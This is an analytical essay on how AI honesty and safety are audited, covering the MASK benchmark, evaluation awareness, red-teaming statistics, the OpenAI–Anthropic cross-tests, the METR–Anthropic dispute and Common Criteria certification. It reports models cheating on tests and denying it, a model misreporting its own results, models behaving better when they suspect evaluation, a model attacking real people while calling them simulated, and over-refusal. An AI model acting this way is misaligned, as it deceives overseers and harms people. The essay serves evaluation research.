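The high scores may also overstate how honest newer models are. The pressure prompts were designed to make seven particular models lie, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. An auditor who red-teamed one of today's top scorers in the same way would probably find more lies than the old prompts reveal.

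### Does a model have beliefs?

MASK's weakest point is its assumption that a model has beliefs. On the standard definition, a lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so something without beliefs can't lie. Ren and colleagues leave open whether models believe things as people do. They define a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to say otherwise.

Ren and colleagues have some evidence that this measures something real. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, and other researchers have found that models use the facts they learn across many different prompts. They also removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked whether it had lied in its earlier answers. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 84% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest.

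A model's report on its own behavior is another statement that could be false. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A tester who relied on the models' own accounts would have reached the wrong conclusion.

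A vendor could also train a model to give the same false answer with or without pressure. If a tobacco company's chatbot always denied that smoking causes cancer, MASK would record an inaccurate belief and no lie. That result might be correct, since the training could have changed what the model represents as true. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion" and warn that rewarding a system for both honesty and a false statement gives it an incentive to believe the falsehood.

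Role-play causes a different dispute. Some MASK prompts explicitly request disinformation. The vendor could say that the model followed its instructions and deceived nobody, because the user knew that the text was false. An auditor could answer that later readers won't know that. MASK doesn't check each case for an intention to mislead. Its developers tried to build that intention into the examples by choosing situations in which somebody could plausibly use the output to deceive.

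An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to say what a model believes. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

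Judged by MASK's method, which is to ask the model, Mythos 5 believed the harm in those situations would be real. But its behavior suggests that it either believed something else or did not care. Evans and colleagues say that a good method of ascribing beliefs should predict what a system does when it acts competently, and asking Mythos 5 did not predict what it did here.

### Judging truth instead of belief

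Evans and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by judging what a model says and ignoring what it believes. Under their standard, a model must not state "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognized as such. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had, what contemporary AI can understand about the topic, and how much certainty people expect in that field. The system's reasons for making the statement don't matter.

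The car chatbot that repeated a mistaken record would probably pass, because none of its information contradicted the record. The chatbot that wrongly denied a recorded crash would fail whether or not it had beliefs. But the misleading reply about the past year would also pass, because it was true. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would consider the reply misleading. A truthful model would have to answer yes.

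Because the standard depends on what contemporary AI can do, it rises as AI improves. A model that passed in 2021 could fail in 2026 without having changed, so a certificate would need an expiry date.

*Truthful AI* describes two kinds of institution to enforce the standard. A certifier would test whole systems before release, and would need extensive access and some assurance that the vendor releases the system that was tested. An adjudicator would rule on individual statements after release, and would need recordings of what the system said and the power to punish violations.

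Testing before release takes a large sample if falsehoods are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a negligent falsehood, a test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of finding none. With 3,000 answers, the chance falls to 5%. A model could also lower its rate of falsehoods by padding its answers with obvious truths. Evans and colleagues therefore want certifiers to search for the worst cases too. They doubt any system could avoid every negligent falsehood, but a certifier could require that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake.

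### Who decides what is false?

Judging truth requires an institution with the authority to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture it. They compare the worst outcome to the "Ministry of Truth" in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A political group might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would serve as precedents. The institution might also come to rely on AI systems it had earlier approved as truthful, so a biased ruling could persist for a long time. Certifiers could also abuse their position by demanding "brainwashed" systems. The same danger would arise if an existing regulator, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, decided which AI output counts as deceptive.

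An authority can also do harm by being slow. Evans and colleagues give the example of a public health agency that wanted its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that Covid-19 was airborne. The claim was correct, but the agency would have found it hard to verify.

Evans and colleagues suggest letting a model express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, for instance that the official adjudicator would probably consider it false. They consider it a warning sign if an opinion is banned even with caveats. They also suggest that rulings should depend more on evidence than on precedent, and that there could be several evaluating bodies instead of one. These safeguards are sensible, but each has a drawback. A vendor could attach the same caveat to every doubtful claim until users stopped reading it. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that having more bodies makes it harder for one group to control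 them all but more likely that some group will control one of them.

### When the model recognizes the test

Tests before release are useful only if they show how a model will behave afterwards. Evans and colleagues noted in 2021 that a system could be truthful during certification but lie to real users if the test conversations differed from real ones. Models now often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

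A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave the same way. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) calls this "evaluation invariance" in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An invariant model's results would be trustworthy however often it recognized a test.

Some evidence suggests that recent models behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative. They come from a couple of days' work, and the comparison covers a single task. Fable 5.2 also misreported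 the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first believed its account and assumed that the graders had made a mistake.

A certificate of honesty could be much weaker if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model takes a test of 500 examples and never lies. If every example is informative, the auditor can be 95% confident that it lies in less than 0.6% of similar situations. In the worst case, though, the model might suspect a test in 96% of the examples and always behave well when it does. Only the other 20 examples would then show how it behaves without that suspicion, and at 95% confidence the auditor could rule out only lying rates above 14%.

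The real loss is probably smaller. A model may mention that it could be in a test without concluding that it is, and it may do the same in ordinary use. UK AISI has tried to measure the difference between testing and ordinary use by comparing its test environment with its staff's real coding tasks. It also built a more realistic simulation, in which models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often.

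When a model is aware of being tested, its good behavior loses more value as evidence than its bad behavior does. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the auditor Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, because Mythos 5 reasoned that way about real people.

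### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, might reveal its beliefs and suspicions without anyone having to ask. Evans and colleagues imagined a lie detector that would compare a model's statements with its internal beliefs.

Attempts to make models more honest by changing their internal activity have had partial success. Ren and colleagues recorded the internal activity of two Llama 2 models under honest and dishonest instructions, then trained them to shift towards the honest pattern. The smaller model's MASK score rose by 7 percentage points and the larger one's by 13. Telling the models to be honest raised the scores by 12 and 9 points respectively, so the instruction worked better than the training for the smaller model. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also uses MASK to test a method that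 adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs.

Anthropic has used similar tools to study test awareness. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, deceptive behavior increased slightly but consistently. This kind of experiment is more informative than counting how often a model mentions tests, because researchers change the suspected cause and observe the effect. But suppressing a pattern may also disturb other parts of the model, so the increase may not come from the change in test awareness alone.

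Anthropic reported that internal readouts linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that this doesn't show whether the choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The figure also depends on a model grader's judgment of each transcript.

A lie detector would have limits even if it worked. It would pass a model that sincerely held false beliefs, and a vendor could evade it by building a model that was hard to interpret. It might also fail on a product made of several models. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company that lies through a spokesperson who believes the claim she repeats, although her colleagues know it is false.

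Auditors also need permission to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which would benefit from such access, argues that auditors need it because models can recognize when they are being tested. It notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluators of the most advanced models to use methods that minimize the risk of deception during tests.

An easier approach is to compare a model's answer with the reasoning it writes beforehand. Using this method, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to give misleading answers. The method works only while models write out their real reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

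### What a behavioral certificate can claim

As with fairness metrics, a certifier can report a named result for a particular version of a model. For example, it could state that with reasoning turned on, the model contradicted the answers it gave when asked neutrally in 4% of MASK's private examples, and evaded or had no consistent belief in another 30%. It should also report how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested and whether that changed its behavior. These results don't justify calling the model honest, because the test leaves out statements that are true but misleading, and the auditor has not seen how the model treats real users.

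Narrower claims about honesty are easier to support. For example, UK AISI published the RealityTest benchmark in June 2026 to check whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It covers text and speech in five languages and bases its questions on how real users ask. The auditor doesn't have to attribute any beliefs to the model, because everyone agrees on the right answer.

Evidence from real use can partly address the problem that models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators search a system's first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, if the users consent. If 300 typical conversations contained none, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such conversations contain a falsehood. The model might still suspect a test in some of them, but the auditor would be observing how it treats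 real customers.

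## Why do auditors and vendors reach different verdicts on the same model?

Naming a metric and a model version narrows a dispute, but two competent teams can still report very different numbers. Some of the widest gaps come from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave to find its faults. Unlike teams running a benchmark, who all use the same questions, red-teamers choose what to ask, how often to ask it and when to stop.

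*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviews recent red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and the research literature. The researchers found no settled answer to basic questions, including what "red teaming" means and what part it could play in regulation. They consider it useful, but argue that treating it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". Their review ends with questions for people planning an exercise, and an auditor and a vendor could save themselves trouble by agreeing on the answers before either starts testing.

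### What varies between two exercises

Two red-team reports on the same model can differ in at least six ways:

- Definition of harm: one team may count only help with violence or crime, while another also counts insults and false claims.
- Access: testers may have the public product, the model without the vendor's outer filters, or the company's internal records.
- Effort: a few people may spend a week on the work, or a large team several months.
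- Number of attempts: testers may make each request once or hundreds of times.
- Success: a partial answer, or a full one surrounded by warnings, may or may not count as a failure of the model.
- Judge: the person or system scoring the replies may be an expert, an ordinary user or a model grader.

Access and effort can vary even when the auditor and the vendor stay the same. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, published three reports within ten weeks on work it did with Anthropic under quite different arrangements. METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checked one of the company's safety arguments in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November, and Bot Mutiny's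 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the staffing for that assessment.

| | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 10 business days of access to the model | "Relatively lightweight" | Over 11 weeks, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff |
| Evidence | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few of METR's own tests | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
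| Anthropic's control over the text | Could review and edit it | Could redact it or veto publication | Could redact non-public information |

Anthropic redacted nothing in October, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's veto still matters, because readers would probably never have learned of a review it had blocked. Employers in New York had a similar power over unfavourable bias audits.

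### From 2% to 87%

The number of attempts can change a result more than anything about the model. Suppose a forbidden request succeeds on 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 0.87

A vendor that tries each request once will report a success rate of about 2%, while an auditor who tries each one 100 times and counts a request as successful if any attempt works will report about 87%.

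Real attempts may not be independent. The 2% could also mean that two requests in every 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do, in which case repeating a request would not change its result. To find out which description is closer to the truth, the auditor needs the results for each request, not just the overall rate.

The better figure for a certificate depends on how people can use the product. The 87% is relevant if a determined attacker has unlimited attempts. If the vendor reliably closes an account after five failed attempts, the chance of success falls to about 10%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

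Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose one tester tries each request once on a model that fails on 5% of attempts, and another tries each request ten times on a model that fails on 1.5% of attempts. They will report failure rates of 5% and about 14%, so the safer model will appear almost three times as dangerous.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They identify two faults that running more attempts would not fix: some comparisons are "apples-to-oranges", like the one above, because the rates describe different things, and others rely on measurements with low validity.

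### Who decides that a reply is unsafe?

Human judges can disagree about a reply even when they follow the same instructions, as they did when grading political answers. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) say in *DICES Dataset* that much work on safety has neglected how views of it vary between populations. They built a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, and a large and varied group of raters judged the chatbot's safety.

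The larger part of the collection has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot. *SimBench* (2025), which uses these conversations to test how well language models imitate human judgments, reports that the 173 raters were balanced by gender and between the United States and India. Each question received 72 responses on average. Raters judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, and could answer "unsure". In one short, friendly exchange, the reply was "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though," which one reader might find considerate and another manipulative.

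An average can hide disagreement between countries. Suppose 36 people in each of two countries rate a reply, and 25 in the first call it unsafe but only 9 in the second. Overall, 34 of the 72 raters, or 47%, consider it unsafe, so it passes by majority vote. A panel from the first country alone would have failed it, with 69% calling it unsafe. The gap between the countries is 44 percentage points, larger than the gap of up to about 23 points that chance can easily produce with 36 raters in each.

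*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes that DICES treats differences among raters as diversity rather than bias. This is sensible when raters disagree about what is offensive or frightening. It works less well for misinformation, which DICES also covers, because a rater can be wrong about a fact. A certifier that uses human raters should say who they were and how it combined their answers, including the "unsure" ones.

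### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, so each company was both an auditor and a vendor. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4o.

The two companies had made very different tradeoffs between refusing to answer and risking a false answer. OpenAI tested all the models, without web access, on facts about real people and on a separate set of short factual questions. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses but also made more false statements. On the short questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect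 answers.

For example, OpenAI asked Opus 4 and o3 for a short biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a 19th-century sculptor. Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information about her, while o3 wrote several paragraphs, which OpenAI counted as correct.

OpenAI's stated rule was that an unsure model should refuse rather than give a wrong answer. But it also concluded that the Claude models' refusals limited their usefulness, and recommended giving the problem specific attention. The rule ranks a refusal above an error but doesn't set how many refusals are acceptable to avoid one error.

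That number can decide which model wins. Suppose two models each get half of their attempted answers right. The cautious one attempts 30 questions out of 100, with 15 right and 15 wrong. The bold one attempts 96, with 48 right and 48 wrong. A right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs k points:

cautious model: 15 − 15k
bold model: 48 − 48k

If the penalty k for a wrong answer is half a point, the bold model wins by 24 to 7.5. If k is two points, the cautious model wins by −15 to −48. An auditor and a vendor who choose different penalties could therefore mark every answer the same way and still rank the models in opposite orders. A hospital would want a high k for questions about drug doses, while someone writing a pub quiz could accept a low one.

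The marking rules also affected the result. In the test about people, a single wrong detail meant that the whole response counted as a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a model makes up. If errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of details right would still fail on about a third of biographies with 20 details each (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33). A vendor could also object that many customers let the model search the web. OpenAI says that the short questions are almost trivial for current models when they can browse.

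Other tests in the exercise left room for disagreement about what counts as success. One checked whether models followed a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them. In one conversation, the developer had told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the verse and gave plain medical advice. Under the test's rule they all failed, but OpenAI rightly considered this a success.

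Grading was another source of error. On a test of resistance to harmful requests, a model grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the replies marked as failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the difference. The grader recognized blunt refusals but often failed replies that redirected the user to something harmless. For example, it failed a reply that listed only legal and safe sites when the user asked for free video downloads. The grader made such mistakes with every model but more often with Claude, which skewed the comparison.

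The same test reported only how models did on the worst tenth of attempts. If a model gave a completely harmful reply to 5% of attempts and a harmless one to the rest, its average score would be 95%, but its score on the worst tenth would be 50%. A vendor could quote one of these numbers and an auditor the other, based on the same replies.

OpenAI had also developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models. It warned that Claude might have other weaknesses that those tests didn't cover, so Claude's good results on some of them are less impressive than they look. OpenAI's models also accept an extra layer of instructions from developers, which Claude lacked. OpenAI left this layer out of one test to make the comparison more direct, which put its own models at a disadvantage. With the layer included, o3 scored above 0.98 on that test. An auditor comparing models would want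 the same setup for all of them, but an OpenAI customer would want to know how o3 performs with the layer.

Anthropic tested for different problems, including sycophancy, self-preservation and helping people with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4. Anthropic's tests often raised somewhat greater concerns about OpenAI's three other models than about Claude. These findings don't contradict OpenAI's, since a model can be cautious about facts and still flatter its users.

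### METR and Anthropic

In November 2026, METR challenged a claim about how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. Such a speedup could make later models arrive faster than outsiders can assess them.

METR and Anthropic had disagreed about automated research before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

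Anthropic's next report, published in August, still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning the models scored too well for the tests to be informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

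METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

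In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the overall verdict that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

For its own assessment, published the same day, METR examined internal benchmark scores, computing budgets, staffing and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) made a broader claim, that the company was developing its systems about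 twice as quickly as a year earlier, without the limit to well-specified tasks.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk, though METR could publish the conclusions themselves freely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

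In its replies, Anthropic conceded most of the substance. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. A British parliamentary committee then asked the company about the redactions. White (2026) replied in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report. She said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She declined to give it to the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

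### Scope, measurement and weight

Agencies that rate companies' environmental and social conduct for investors also disagree with one another. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six such agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged only 0.54, and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" sorts 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying, and estimates how much weight each rating agency gives each category. It then divides the disagreement between agencies into three parts. Scope is disagreement that arises because one agency covers a category and another doesn't. Measurement is the disagreement that would remain in the shared categories if both agencies used the same weights. For instance, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of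 lawsuits. Weight is the remainder, and reflects how much importance each agency gives each category.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. An agency's overall view of a company seemed to influence its scores in individual categories, which was part of the measurement problem. An auditor with a strong opinion of a vendor could make the same mistake.

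The proportions may differ for AI. The disagreement over refusals, for example, was mostly about weight. But the method is useful for working out what METR and Anthropic disagreed about.

Anthropic and METR used different baselines. In August, Anthropic publicly compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the company's progress in October with its own past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the rate of progress had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without that contribution would be 1.2. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives about 1.7, so "twice the old rate" and "less than twice the rate without AI" could both be true. The real factor is probably somewhat higher than 1.7, because AI was already helping somewhat during the earlier period.

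The result also depended on which models were included. In its main analysis, METR used a score that combines many benchmarks and found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from all developers reduced this to 1.4 times. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz points out that an earlier estimate, made before the newest internal models were added, was about 1.7.

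Measurement made a larger difference. Changing the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The number was far higher in staff polls in October, when employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people had voted with emoji reactions on Slack.

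Even if the staff were right, the company could progress at far less than 12 times its old rate. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for training runs that AI does not speed up. The project would then take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, making it about 1.8 times faster.

Outsiders cannot calculate how much of the disagreement comes from weighing the evidence differently, because METR relied on interviews and internal data as well as benchmarks, and redactions conceal much of what it considered.

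Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's method also has no category for the step from a score to a verdict, where METR and Anthropic differed most clearly. Their numbers were almost identical. The estimate of 1.97 was below two, but the evidence was far too uncertain to show whether the true figure was too. They disagreed largely about what Anthropic should have told the public and how to define its threshold.

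Anthropic wrote that definition itself and had recently changed it (*Risk Report*, 2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version in force since July. To cross the threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion is open to some doubt because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and the increase might be less than double when measured against its fastest earlier rate, as the policy requires.

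On November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. If the policy had said only "observe", the company could have looked at the same evidence and announced that it had not met the threshold.

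## How does Common Criteria certify security without one definition of secure?

Anthropic judged its own progress against a threshold it had written. Makers of firewalls, smart cards and operating systems have a similar freedom under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. A vendor publishes a document stating how its product protects information and under which conditions, and an outside laboratory tests the product against that document, so nobody has to settle what "secure" means in general. Vendors have used the scheme since about 2000, long enough for researchers to study how well this works.

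### From a boundary to a certificate

The vendor first draws a boundary around the hardware and software that the laboratory will examine, which may be a whole product or only part of one. Everything outside the boundary belongs to the "operational environment", which the laboratory doesn't test. Common Criteria (2022) warns against presenting an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product.

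Next, the vendor writes a security target, which sets out what the vendor claims the product does and what the vendor assumes about its environment. For example, the vendor can assume that the customer's directory server will check passwords, in which case the laboratory has no reason to test password checking.

A vendor can write its target from scratch or base it on a protection profile, a public set of requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. Government agencies, customers and groups of vendors write profiles.

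The target contains two kinds of requirement. Functional requirements describe what the product must do, such as record failed logins. Assurance requirements describe how closely the laboratory must check, for instance by reading design documents or trying to break in. The standard bundles the assurance requirements into seven levels, which Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), a trade magazine's guide, describes roughly as follows:

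| Level | What the evaluation involves |
|---|---|
| 1 | Testing that the product functions correctly |
| 2 | Testing with the help of design information from the vendor |
| 3 | Methodical testing, a check for security engineering in the design, and a search for obvious vulnerabilities |
| 4 | Methodical review of the design and development practices, and an independent search for vulnerabilities |
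| 5 | Examination of a partly formal design made with specialized security techniques |
| 6 | Partly formal verification, and a systematic search for hidden channels that could leak information |
| 7 | Formal verification of the design |

A higher assurance level means closer checking, not stronger protection. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro describes a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. Shapiro writes that he could build software that very reliably paints it red and get a level 4 certificate.

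An accredited commercial laboratory tests the product using a common method that lists the checks for each requirement. A national certifier, such as the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in the United States, reviews the laboratory's work and publishes the security target and a short report. The laboratory's detailed findings stay confidential. Under a mutual recognition arrangement, other member countries accept the certificate within certain limits.

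According to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how these evaluations fail, the certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that a national certifier reviewed the work. It doesn't mean that the product has no vulnerabilities, and it doesn't cover the next version.

### Windows 2000

Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002, Microsoft's first under Common Criteria. The company had spent three years and millions of dollars on it, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002).

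The core requirements came from the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the agency adapted from a 1985 Defense Department standard. The agency wrote the profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection from accidental or casual breaches. It said the profile was not intended to protect against determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumed that administrators were neither careless nor hostile, and that the same organization managed the system and every computer it communicated with.

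The laboratory, SAIC, installed Windows 2000 in five configurations, ran Microsoft's automated tests on each, and wrote its own tests for areas it thought Microsoft had missed. NIAP accepted the laboratory's findings in its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). NIAP expected customers to use the system in "a relatively benign environment", but it warned that authorized users might try to bypass the security controls, whereas the NSA had assumed in the profile that they would cooperate.

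The certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one additional fix. Among other things, the laboratory did not evaluate e-mail services, web-based applications or firewall functions. NIAP stated in its report that the certificate was not a government endorsement. Microsoft (2002), however, told customers that the certificate demonstrated its "ongoing commitment to deliver more secure systems".

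Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said the profile's assumptions meant that customers shouldn't connect the computer to the internet, run e-mail, or install software from developers they didn't completely trust. In his view, the certificate confirmed that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. He conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time. In a later message, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), he also objected to the profile's statement that it suited a "moderate" level of risk, which he blamed on a kind of grade inflation.

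Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that nobody had said the profile was enough for a computer on the internet. The security target was public, and customers were supposed to compare it with their own needs. Jarvis agreed with Shapiro that the certificate was worthless to a customer who didn't make that comparison.

They also disagreed about how much code evaluators inspect at level 4. Shapiro said they inspect essentially none, and compared the evaluation to an accounting audit in which the auditor checks that the paperwork exists but never checks the numbers. Jarvis quoted the official method, which requires evaluators to examine a sample of the code and lets them choose its size. Microsoft had told customers that the laboratory conducted "exhaustive testing at the source-code level". Jarvis has the better evidence on this point, and the method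 he quoted requires more inspection than Shapiro described and less than Microsoft claimed.

The defense is right that the certificate was accurate and its assumptions were public. Shapiro could make his criticism only because the NSA had published them. But publication helps only customers who read the documents, and Microsoft's security target alone ran to 121 pages. A buyer who relied on the press release would have had little reason to suspect that the profile did not cover determined attackers.

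### How the scheme dealt with weak targets

Under the older system, two vendors of similar products could hold certificates at the same level for different requirements. A vendor could also improve its chances of certification by claiming less. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera whose certification report stated that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products refer to one another, found that some vendors responded to a newly discovered vulnerability by narrowing the scope of certification instead of fixing the flaw.

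The United States took the choice of requirements away from vendors. Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a vendor's guide, reports that in 2013 NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on levels because buyers could not easily compare the results. Vendors must now follow an approved profile under a rule called exact conformance. For example, a firewall's security target must contain every mandatory requirement in the firewall profile and nothing that the profile doesn't allow. NIAP can enforce this because certification satisfies the purchasing policy for US national security systems (NIAP, 2023).

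A profile could still leave out what matters most about a product. According to the testing laboratory atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, NIAP requires profiles to cover a product's core functionality, meaning the main purpose the vendor markets it for. NIAP may also ask why a product with wireless networking has not claimed the requirements for wireless devices.

Exact conformance makes products easier to compare, but Patel points out that it gives up the graded depth of the seven levels. A vendor whose product does more than the profile requires can't use the certificate to prove it. Profile writers must also choose tests that can be run on every product in the category, so behavior that is hard to test may get little attention.

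Member countries also limited which of one another's certificates they recognize. In the early 2000s, they broadly accepted certificates up to level 4. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, under the 2014 arrangement they recognize evaluations against profiles that members developed together, and other evaluations only up to level 2. A new certificate like the one for Windows 2000 would no longer get automatic recognition abroad at level 4.

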